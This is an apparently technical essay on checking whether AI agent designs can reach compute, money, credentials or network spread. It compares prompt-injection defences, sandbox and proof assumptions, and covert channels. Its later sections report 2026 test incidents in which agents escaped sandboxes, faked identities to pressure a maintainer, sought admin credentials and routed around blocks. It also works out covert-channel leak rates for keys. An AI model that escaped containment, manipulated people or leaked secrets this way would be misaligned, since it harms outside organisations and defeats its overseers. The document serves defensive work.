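Suppose a company checks 1,010 designs, of which 10 can reach a target resource. A sound check flags all 10. If it also flags 30% of the other 1,000, reviewers receive 310 flags, of which 3.2% are correct. If it flags only 5% of the others, they receive 60 flags, of which 16.7% are correct. The table assumes two hours of review per flag and adds an unsound check for comparison. All the figures are invented.

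| Check | Dangerous designs flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, flags 30% of harmless designs | 10 | 300 | 3.2% | 620 hours |
| Sound, flags 5% of harmless designs | 10 | 50 | 16.7% | 120 hours |
| Unsound, flags 1% of harmless designs | 8 | 10 | 44.4% | 36 hours |

The unsound check saves 84 hours compared with the better sound one, but it misses two dangerous designs. It is the better choice only if each miss harms the company less than 42 hours of review would.

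This comparison assumes that reviewers never approve a dangerous design by mistake. After dismissing 30 false alarms in a row, a reviewer may not read the next flag carefully. If reviewers working through 310 flags wrongly approved 3 of the 10 dangerous designs, the company would deploy more dangerous designs than if it had used the unsound check and reviewed its 18 flags properly.

The company could also skip the review and reject everything the check flags. For every dangerous design it stopped, it would lose 30 harmless ones with the 30% check, or five with the 5% check. This is worthwhile only if deploying one dangerous design would do more harm than losing that many useful ones.

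### The cost in ordinary software

In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) compared Capslock, Google's tool for finding what Go programs can reach, with their own tool, also called GoLeash, which monitors programs as they run. Whenever a program makes a request to the operating system, GoLeash traces the chain of function calls behind it to find the package responsible, skipping Go's standard library. It records what each package does during a trial period, then reports any package that does something new, and it can stop the program.

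They ran both tools on five large applications, including Kubernetes. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Packages | Number |
|---|---|
| Analysed by Capslock and seen running by GoLeash | 288 |
| Analysed by Capslock but never seen running | 1,056 |
| Seen running but missing from Capslock's graph | 365 |

79% of the packages that Capslock analysed didn't run in the tests. Some of them might run with a different customer's settings or an attacker's input, so not all of them are false alarms. But a company that enforced Capslock's results unchanged would be allowing for a lot of code that its own work may never use.

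The 365 packages that Capslock missed, 56% of those that ran, are a bigger problem for a reachability check. Programs typically reached them through reflection or plug-ins. An overly cautious tool can therefore still miss paths, so a high rate of false alarms is no evidence that a check is sound.

An overly cautious check can also hide an attack. Cesarano and colleagues planted code that sends system data to an outside server, one package at a time. They counted an attack as detected if the code needed a privilege that the tool, either GoLeash or Capslock, had not already attributed to that package. In the 288 packages both tools covered, GoLeash detected 284 attacks and Capslock 176. Capslock's categories are broader, with a single one for reading and writing files, so it had often already reported every privilege the planted code needed.

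GoLeash raised no false alarms when the researchers measured its effect on speed. This was inevitable because they tested it on the same workload they had used to record normal behaviour. In real use, a legitimate function that runs only at the end of the financial year could trigger a false alarm if it didn't run during the trial period.

### The cost for agents

Researchers have measured how much caution limits agents by counting the tasks they complete with information-flow control turned on. *SPA* is the closest to a reachability check, because it accepts or rejects a plan before any tool runs. Its planner, a language model, writes a complete plan from six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, asking an isolated model to read some text, or choosing between two branches. A checker then works out the labels on all the data in the plan. It rejects the plan if secret data would reach a tool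 that isn't allowed to receive it, or if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input. The planner gets no second attempt, so a rejected plan ends the task.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The flow check reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none, but it also reduced task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. Those averages give more weight to groups of tasks with more attacks. Counting every task equally, the agent completed 51 tasks without the check and 27 with it. The check stopped about 53% of all trials, typically because the plan passed one tool's output to a more sensitive tool.

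Many of these rejections are for paths that the system could actually follow. If an agent pays an invoice that arrived by email, whoever wrote the email can choose the account that receives the money, even when the invoice is legitimate. A more precise analysis would still find this path, so the agent can do the task only if a trusted person or system confirms the account number.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planner continue after a block. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES hides the data behind a variable name. The planner can use the variable without reading the data, or have an isolated model summarise it. It can also read the data directly, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and many later calls are blocked.

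The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. Both use GPT-4o, and the figures are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed without policy checks | Tasks completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With the checks on, no attack genuinely succeeded against either agent. Hiding data made the work harder even without the checks, partly because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. But hiding data also kept the conversation trusted for longer, so the checks reduced FIDES's performance far less than the ordinary agent's. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

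Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed and found that the policy had stopped most of them as intended. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other failures were avoidable. In one, the agent made the conversation untrusted by requesting a list of Slack channels, even though the user had already named the channel it needed.

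CaMeL, also from 2025, is stricter because its planner has to write the program without seeing any tool results. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) run of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on a different set of tasks and kept 31.0% of the useful work. For three agents, including one that worked on GitHub, CaMeL completed no tasks because its planner could not work out the full data flow in advance.

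Both of those papers compare CaMeL with a system of their own, so there was little incentive to get the best results from CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also points out that CaMeL's planner needs the format of each tool's output before it writes the program. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, and without them CaMeL can't complete a reasonable share of tasks. Failures caused by poor documentation can therefore be mistaken for failures caused by CaMeL's security restrictions.

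*APPA* is designed around what happens after a block. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent which of these could make the call acceptable:

- completing a step that the policy requires first
- getting approval for that exact call, once
- passing the data through a trusted function, for example one that removes personal details
- starting a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the untrusted data and returns an answer in a fixed format.

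On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios written by APPA's own developers, agents completed 87% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of tasks. This fell to 56.5% without temporary copies and 35.0% without the suggested remedies, and no attacks succeeded in either case.

This is good evidence that a strict check prevents much less useful work when the agent has a safe way to continue. But Bench-Corp is a favourable test for APPA, because APPA's developers wrote the scenarios to test recovery. On AgentThreatBench, whose tasks came from other researchers, the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks.

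### Why these figures can't rank the systems

| System | Tasks completed with flow control | Test | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 29.0% | AgentDojo | The task ends |
| FIDES | 50.0% | AgentDojo | The planner can try something else |
| CaMeL, as run for *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | AgentDojo | The planner can rewrite its program |
| APPA | 87% to 91% | Bench-Corp | The agent gets a list of remedies |

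The table doesn't show that APPA is three times as useful as SPA, because the models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to several from 2026, and Bench-Corp has different tasks from AgentDojo. APPA's developers left AgentDojo out because recent models already resist its attacks and its tasks rarely continue after the agent has read untrusted data.

The labels are also partly a choice. Costa and colleagues treated a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the body of every email counted as untrusted. A company that trusted emails from its own staff would see fewer blocks.

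The result depends just as much on the baseline. In the FIDES results, FIDES with checks scores 34 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent without checks and 11 points lower than FIDES without checks, but 8 points higher than an ordinary agent with checks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes earlier studies for comparing a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. In practice, many unprotected agents do have to ask. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, needs the user's approval for any tool call that does more than read. The paper therefore counts how many approvals each agent would need. On AgentDojo, even basic flow control reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

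The Prudentia agent can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. This saves time, but a user who skims the email may vouch for an eleventh job that an attacker added.

None of these studies measured a reachability check, and their figures don't show whether one would block more or fewer tasks overall than these systems do. It would block more in one respect, because it never trusts the planner, while SPA, FIDES and CaMeL do as long as the planner has read only trusted text. But these systems protect actions such as adding a calendar event, and a reachability check covers only compute, money, credentials and network spread, so it would allow many of the tasks that they block.

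### The case for rejecting most designs

Someone who favours a very strict check can argue that wrongly passing a design is worse than wrongly rejecting one. A company whose harmless design is rejected loses some work and can redesign the software next week. But if the check passes a design that can copy itself to outside machines, repairing the design doesn't remove the copies, and each of them can make more. Nobody can put an upper limit on the harm, so it may be quite acceptable to reject 30 harmless designs to stop one dangerous one.

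A path that is hard to find may still be used. An accident might need a rare combination of settings, but an attacker will look for that combination. Developers also reuse frameworks and tools, so one missed path could be present in thousands of agents.

The company would choose too lenient a check if it counted only its own losses, which is also a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company. If its agent spreads, much of the damage falls on the owners of the machines it spreads to, while the company bears the full loss from every design it rejects.

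### The case against a check that rejects ordinary software

A strict check protects nobody if people stop using it. This can happen with the approval step for Copilot's builds, which GitHub decided to let administrators turn off.

Developers of security tools also give up some protection when a stricter version would be unusable. To limit false alarms, Santra and colleagues gave a lower label to files their analyser couldn't identify. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee than noninterference for FIDES, one that stops data from being copied to the wrong place but allows the agent's choice of actions to reveal something about it. They judged that noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. These examples don't show how often companies switch off a check they already have.

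A waiver can do more damage than having no check. Suppose a check raises five false alarms and finds one real path in a design, and a manager who has seen the false alarms signs a waiver for the whole design. The real path then has written approval. An overly strict check also gives engineers little reason to fix anything. The graph-only check, for instance, returned the same verdict on the maintenance agent before and after its redesign.

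This argument is strong against a crude check but weaker against strictness itself. If engineers can remove most false alarms without missing real paths, they should do that before considering a weaker check.

### Which ways of reducing false alarms are safe

| Method | Does the check stay sound? |
|---|---|
| Use a proved limit on what a wrapper allows | Yes, if the proof covers the code that runs |
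| Give separate labels to separate pieces of data | Yes, if each label covers everything that influenced that piece |
| Split the design into isolated parts | Yes, if the platform enforces the separation and labels whatever crosses it |
| Ignore code that did not run in tests | Only if something blocks that code in use |
| Ignore calls or code that the analyser could not follow | No |
| Trust code that cleans its input | Only for the uses that the cleaning makes safe |
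| Suppress a flag after review | Only while everything the reviewer relied on stays the same |

SPA's checker combines the labels on all of a tool's inputs, so one untrusted input is enough to block the call. Checking each input's label separately would help with many of the tasks that SPA rejects. Suppose an agent has to email a summary of a web page to the user's manager. The text is untrusted, but the address came from the user. A rule that requires only the address to be trusted would allow the email, and an attacker still could not choose who received it. The researchers suggest rules of this kind to recover rejected tasks. The check would still need a confidentiality label on the text, because the summary might contain a secret.

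APPA's temporary copies are one way to split a design. A copy might pass the main agent only a ticket number and one of four urgency levels. Each copy has to start with all the restrictions that already apply to the main agent. Otherwise, an agent that had read a cloud key could start an unrestricted copy that has the key and can send it out. This fixed format alone doesn't justify trusting the copy's answer, because an attacker who controls the copy can report a trivial fault as urgent.

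Santra and colleagues point out that whether cleaned input data is safe depends on where it goes. For example, a function that removes HTML tags can make a comment safe to show on a web page, but the same comment could still delete files if the agent ran it as a command. An analyst should treat a cleaning function's output as safe only at the destination the function was written for, and only after proving that it works there.

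Leaving a route unchecked can make a system look more useful. APPA's developers built two set-ups from FIDES's published mechanisms to compare with APPA. In ordinary conditions with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of these set-ups completed 72.5% of the AgentThreatBench tasks, while APPA completed 64.2%. The whole gap came from tasks that used the agent's memory, where that set-up's policy did not check what passed from memory to the user. When a prompt encouraged the agents to follow instructions they found in their data, 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded against that set-up.

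A reviewer's decision to suppress a flag can become wrong after a later change. For example, a reviewer might dismiss a path because a folder contains no keys, and someone might add a key a month later. The record should therefore identify the exact path and the facts that made it harmless, and the suppression should expire when any of them changes. APPA limits approvals in a similar way, tying each one to a single call with exact arguments.

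### What to do when the analysis can't tell

Suppose an agent uses a closed-source program to convert documents. The program may or may not open network connections, and the analyst can't inspect its code. There are three ways to treat the unknown:

| Treatment | Result for the converter | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The design can't use it | The company loses a harmless tool |
| Pass | The design can use it freely | The converter may contain the missing path |
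| Enforce at run time | The design can use it in a container with no network | The converter may stop working if it needs the network |

Passing code that the check cannot analyse is the worst general rule, because an attacker could then get a malicious tool through just by obfuscating its code.

A check that fails every unknown is sound, but it would exclude much ordinary software. More than half of the packages that Cesarano and colleagues saw running were missing from Capslock's graph. An analyst who treated each missing package as a failure would have to reject all five applications, including Kubernetes.

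Run-time enforcement is often a good compromise. If the converter runs in a container with no network, the analyst doesn't need to know whether its code tries to open a connection. The check is still sound if the container works and the converter has no other way out. The slowdown can be small. GoLeash added 1.3% to 5.1% to the processor time for each request, though the overhead differs for containers and other methods.

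The enforcement has to stop the action before it happens, not just record it. APPA's developers give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company in a single call. A monitor that checked only what the agent had read before the call would allow it, and would detect the ledger read only after the email had been sent. APPA avoids this by working out which label the call would produce before the call runs.

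When a tool has no label for its output, APPA marks the output "unknown" and lets the agent continue. If that output later reaches a sensitive action, a trusted function tries to assign a proper label, and APPA blocks the action if the function can't. Engineers therefore don't have to label every tool before using the agent. APPA's developers prove that this never allows anything that complete labels would have blocked, as long as the trusted functions assign labels that are strict enough.

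The drawback is that an agent can be blocked halfway through a job. It might cancel an old hosting contract and only then find that it can't sign the new one. For jobs like this, the engineer should resolve the unknowns before deployment, even if that means rejecting the design.

### Matching strictness to what is at stake

A company doesn't have to apply one level of strictness to everything. It could set the level according to the most that a missed path could cost:

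| Possible loss | Examples | Treatment of unknowns | Permitted ways to reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known upper limit | Connecting to any host; creating machines without a cap; issuing new keys | Fail, unless enforcement covers every route | Only methods that keep the check sound |
| Large but capped | Four machines at up to $288 a day in total | Enforce at run time | Sound methods, plus waivers for single paths that lapse when the design changes |
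| Small and capped | $50 in total, payable only to a stationery supplier | Pass, and keep a record | Any method |

The caps themselves always need a proof or a limit that the provider enforces, because an unproved cap doesn't limit the loss.

The earlier ratio gives a rough way to choose between the levels. Suppose rejecting a useful design costs the company $10,000, and the check raises 30 false alarms for every real path. Rejecting everything it flags makes sense only if a miss would cost more than $300,000. An agent that can spend at most $50 can't cause that large a loss through its spending. But nobody can rule out a far greater loss from an agent that can copy itself to any machine on the internet, so the company should reject that design even if only a crude check flags it.

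The most serious objection to this scheme is that an agent can exchange one resource for another. If it can pay its $50 to anyone, it can rent a server, and there is no known upper limit on what a copy of the agent could do on that server. Treating small payments leniently would then undermine the strict treatment of network spread.

The scheme can meet this objection by adding a rule that treats each resource as strictly as the worst thing it could turn into. A $50 allowance belongs in the top row if the agent can pay it to anyone, but in the bottom row if only the stationery supplier can receive it. The maintenance agent's cluster tool starts in the top row because the model can choose the machines' role and start-up script. It moves to the middle row once an administrator has fixed both and capped the number of machines.

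This rule makes the scheme much less lenient than the table suggests. Without restrictions, an agent can use any of the four resources to get the others, so almost every design starts in the top row. An engineer can move a resource down only by showing, with a sound check, that the agent can't convert it into something worse. The company therefore has to do the strict analysis first, and can be lenient only about amounts.

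Separate limits also add up, so the row should depend on the total cap for all the agents that one mistake or attacker could affect at once.

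## What a passing result does not guarantee

However strict the check, a pass is a result about the graph, namely that it contains no path to a target resource. The running system has no such path either, provided that several other things are true:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Trusted components work as described | A bug that an agent can use |
| Data travels only through the channels in the graph | A signal in something nobody meant to carry data |
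| People do nothing for the agent beyond what the graph shows | Someone opens an account because the agent asked |
| The running system is the one the engineer checked | A new tool, role or setting |
| Nobody can work out a key by calculation | An advance in code-breaking |

Engineers rarely write down the assumption that encryption will not be broken, but it can fail like the others. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The details were still unclear.

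### Bugs in trusted components

The maintenance agent passed partly because the engineer trusted the container software to keep the tests off the network. If a bug in that software lets a program out, the graph is missing an edge. Models can now find such bugs. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was testing combined previously unknown flaws to get from closed test environments onto the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

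The check can show how much a passing result depends on each trusted component. The engineer marks one component as untrusted, reruns the check, and repeats this for each of the others. If the container is untrusted, the maintenance agent fails on network spread. If the cluster wrapper is untrusted, the agent fails on compute and money, unless the cloud's own settings also cap the group at four machines and the wrapper can't change those settings. Ten trusted components take ten extra runs, and testing every pair takes another 45. OpenAI has since adopted a similar goal for its research systems, that no single compromised workload or supporting service should be enough to give internet access.

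### What the seL4 proofs establish

Another response is to make the trusted part small enough to prove correct. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the program that controls how every other program on a machine may use memory and devices. Its verified code is about 10,000 lines long, while Linux has millions of lines. Programs on seL4 act through capabilities, which the kernel stores where no program can alter them directly.

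Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, describe what the kernel enforces by means of a policy, which is a graph much like the one in a reachability check. Its nodes are components, and its edges are rights such as reading, writing and sending messages. They prove two theorems, with a computer checking every step:

- **Integrity.** When the kernel acts for a component, it changes only what the policy lets that component change.
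- **Authority confinement.** If all permissions are within the policy before the kernel acts, they are still within it afterwards.

Each theorem covers one call to the kernel. The state after one call is the starting state for the next, so the limits hold over any number of calls. An engineer can therefore put a bound on what an untrusted component will change without reading its code.

Their example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and must never let data pass between them. An untrusted copy of Linux carries the traffic, and a small manager replaces it with a fresh copy whenever the user switches networks. The theorems limit what the Linux copy can change and which permissions it can gain. They don't cover the manager, which has access to both networks, so the engineer has to prove separately that it never connects one copy to both. The purse needed its own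 proof for the same reason.

The theorems also hold only for policies that meet certain conditions. For example, a policy must treat two components as one if either can send capabilities to the other, much as the take-grant model merges subjects into an island. Sewell and colleagues had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant rules step by step, but ran into trouble because one kernel call can do the work of several take-grant steps, and a permission that a later step needs may have moved by then. They avoided this problem by comparing every state with a fixed policy.

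Later proofs added confidentiality, and on some processors the proofs extend to the binary code that the machine runs, so the engineer no longer has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, including these assumptions:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the ARM version, are correct. They include the code that manages the processor's caches.
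- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- No device that can write directly to memory misbehaves.

A network card that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so the engineer has to leave such devices out or verify their drivers. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing, so one component might still signal to another by how long an operation takes.

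The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since it finished the first proof in 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and other defects in versions the proofs don't cover, such as the multicore version. The project is reporting on its own work, but its record suggests that a reviewer's time is better spent on the assumptions than on the proofs.

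seL4 wouldn't be enough for the maintenance agent, which also depends on Amazon's and GitHub's software. The company can't verify either, but it can give them less to enforce, for instance by keeping the deployment key out of GitHub altogether.

### Covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it sent none of the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

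- Storage that the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's work, which its owner has to see.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for information at all. By switching between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, a program can slow the machine in a pattern that another program can read.

The maintenance agent could leak information by varying the machine-hours it uses, because they appear on a daily invoice. It can use up to 96 machine-hours a day, so an invoice in whole machine-hours has 97 possible values and can carry about 6.6 bits. If the agent knew a 256-bit key, it could send the key over 39 days to anyone who saw the invoices.

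Other channels are faster. These times assume no noise:

| Secret | Size | At one bit a second | At one bit a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | 256 bits | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| Files that define a small agent | 50 kilobytes | 4.6 days | 9 months |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 250,000 years | 15 million years |

Slow channels are therefore a serious risk for keys but almost no risk for weights. Noise slows a leak but doesn't prevent it, because, as Lampson points out, a suitable code can get the message through however small the program's effect on the system. Even if one bit in ten arrived wrong, a channel carrying one bit a second could send the key in about eight minutes with the best possible code. A hundred cooperating agents, each with its own channel of one bit a minute, could send it in three minutes.

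Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel that could leak data in even a moderately complex system. He proposed letting the customer control what goes into each channel, for example by having the system slow the program down or add pointless disk reads. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. This works best with keys that expire. If a 256-bit key expires after an hour, a channel limited to one bit a minute can leak only 60 bits, and an attacker would still have to guess the other 196. Keeping the key away from every untrusted component is safer still, because a component can't leak a key it has never read.

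### People as a path

An agent that can only send messages can still ask someone else to act. A customer-service agent might tell a customer to pay a late fee into a new account, or persuade a colleague to open a hosting account, without using any permission in the graph.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent being tested at AISI in July 2026 created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. People can also give an agent access without being deceived. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee whose AI assistant couldn't get into the company's internal documents. The employee asked whether a new access token would get it in, and it did. The story comes from NordLayer, which sells security products, but what the employee did is ordinary.

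The strict way to model an agent's influence over people is to treat everyone who reads its output as an untrusted component who might do anything in their power that the agent requests. Nearly every useful agent then fails the check. For example, an agent that summarises reports for one manager has a path to the manager's bank card, and the only way to remove that path is to stop the manager from reading the summaries.

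The alternative is to leave people out of the graph and state that omission next to the verdict. The check can then distinguish good designs from bad ones, but it no longer covers persuasion, a risk that grows with the number of people the agent contacts. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending money, an agent that wrote to 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of getting at least one payment.

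Leaving people out of the graph is the better general rule, except for anyone whose job is to grant what the agent lacks. The people who approve the maintenance agent's builds or add sites to its list belong in the graph as trusted components, so that the engineer can examine what these people see before they approve something. For everyone else, limiting how many people the agent can contact reduces the risk but does not remove it.

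### Changes after the check

A pass applies to the design on the day of the check. A week later, a colleague may add a tool, an administrator may widen a role, or a library update may add a network connection. A missing file can also change what an agent reads. TechRadar reports another case from NordLayer, in which a programming assistant usually took its access token from a settings file. When it worked on a copy of the project without that file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed more passwords.

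Changes can also happen at the other end of a connection. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's documentation that permission to connect covers the whole destination, not just the operation the company has in mind. The maintenance agent passed on the assumption that its twelve hosts only serve pages, so a new feature on one of them could invalidate the result even if the company changes nothing.

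A live system may differ from what its own engineers believe about it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in 2026 that used AI models to test a staging copy of AISI's research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. They found a five-step path that AISI hadn't known about, and the same weakness existed in the live platform. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

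An agent working alone on the running system found this path, and so did a model directed by a security researcher. Models that only read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took more staff time than either other method. AISI doesn't say how the misconfiguration arose, so it may have been there from the start. One model found the path for under £150 in usage charges, so a weekly search at that price would cost less than £8,000 a year, plus staff time. A search can reveal edges missing from the graph, but it can't prove that no path exists.

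The engineer should run the check again after any of these:

- a new or updated tool, library or container image
- a change to a role, access policy, key or spending limit
- a new data store, approved host, sub-agent or human approver
- a change in a provider's defaults, features or billing rules
- news of a flaw in a trusted component
- any sign that the agent has used a path the graph doesn't contain
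- a switch to a more capable model.

A new model doesn't change the graph, because the check already assumes the worst about the model's behaviour. But a more capable model is more likely to find a bug in a trusted component, so the engineer should reconsider which components to trust. AISI judged open internet access acceptable when testing earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

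Many changes happen without anyone telling the engineer, so a program should regularly compare the live settings with the graph. If dangerous changes happen at random times, a comparison every 90 days leaves each one in place for 45 days on average, while a nightly comparison leaves it for 12 hours.

### The 2026 incidents

In several evaluations during 2026, test agents reached the systems of real organisations, either through a path the set-up had left open or by breaking through a boundary the testers had relied on. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* draws the same distinction.

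| Who ran the test | What let the agents through | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internet access left on by mistake | Open path |
| AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose | Open path |
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a shared service | Broken boundary |
| Trajectory Labs | Internet access, then blocks that left other routes | Open path, then incomplete blocks |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environments had left it on, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

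In one of these runs, a model tried to publish a software package. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. It tried to obtain funds and failed. A spending ban alone still wouldn't have stopped it, because it then found a free email provider, opened the account and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.

A reachability check looks for open paths. Anthropic's set-up would have failed the check because the test machines could connect to the internet, provided the engineer got this fact from the machines' settings or a trial connection. It would have passed if the engineer had based the graph on the models' instructions.

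AISI's set-up would also have failed the check, but AISI already knew that its agents were online. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The useful part of the result for AISI would have been the list of what its agents could do online, such as opening accounts and proposing changes to other people's software.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, and many were supposed to have no contact with one another. But they could all use a shared service for installing software, and the service had its own internet connection. This design could have passed a check only if the service was marked as trusted. Otherwise, the graph would have contained a path from every agent to the internet and to every other agent. So a check could have shown that the isolation of all the agents depended on one program, though it couldn't have found the flaws.

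OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, but according to its timeline, agents were back on the internet the same day. One of its teams had noticed unapproved internet access in late May, but the people who led the July repair didn't know how significant that access was. Adding the observed path to the graph and running a new check in May would have shown what else the agents could now reach.

In October, Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the answers to ten maths problems that didn't exist. The agents could use the website of Epoch AI, which develops the real problem set. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that they began looking for administrators' credentials and impersonating Epoch's staff. The testers moved the agents to a local copy of the site and blocked the real one in several ways, but each time an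 agent found another route to the site or its public content. Each block closed one route and left many others open, so a list of permitted hosts is safer because it blocks every other host by default.

Better-behaved models would make such incidents rarer, but the access paths would remain. In November, Anthropic tested six models in deliberately weakened environments. Exame reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, while the best-behaved models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. These rates don't apply to everyday use, but at 0.6%, 1,000 such runs would include six cases of misuse on average.

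### What a reviewer should demand in writing

Without a written record, a reviewer can't tell a pass from a "don't know". The record should contain six things:

| Item | What it should state | Example from the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Every forbidden operation and every limit, with the period each limit covers | At most four machines at once; at most $288 a day in machine charges |
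| Graph | Every component, channel and permission, and whether each edge comes from code, live settings or documentation | The build machine's access to the deployment key, from GitHub's live settings |
| Trusted components | What the check trusts each one to do, the evidence for it, and which verdicts change if it fails | Container software: keeps tests offline; documentation only; network spread would fail |
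| Unknowns | Code the analyser couldn't follow, and any channels or people left out | Timing signals; persuasion of anyone except the approvers |
| Date | When the engineer ran the check, and on which versions and settings | The day of the last run, with a saved copy of the cloud and build settings |
| Re-check triggers | The changes that cancel the pass, and who watches for each | Any change to build approval, watched by the administrator of the build system |
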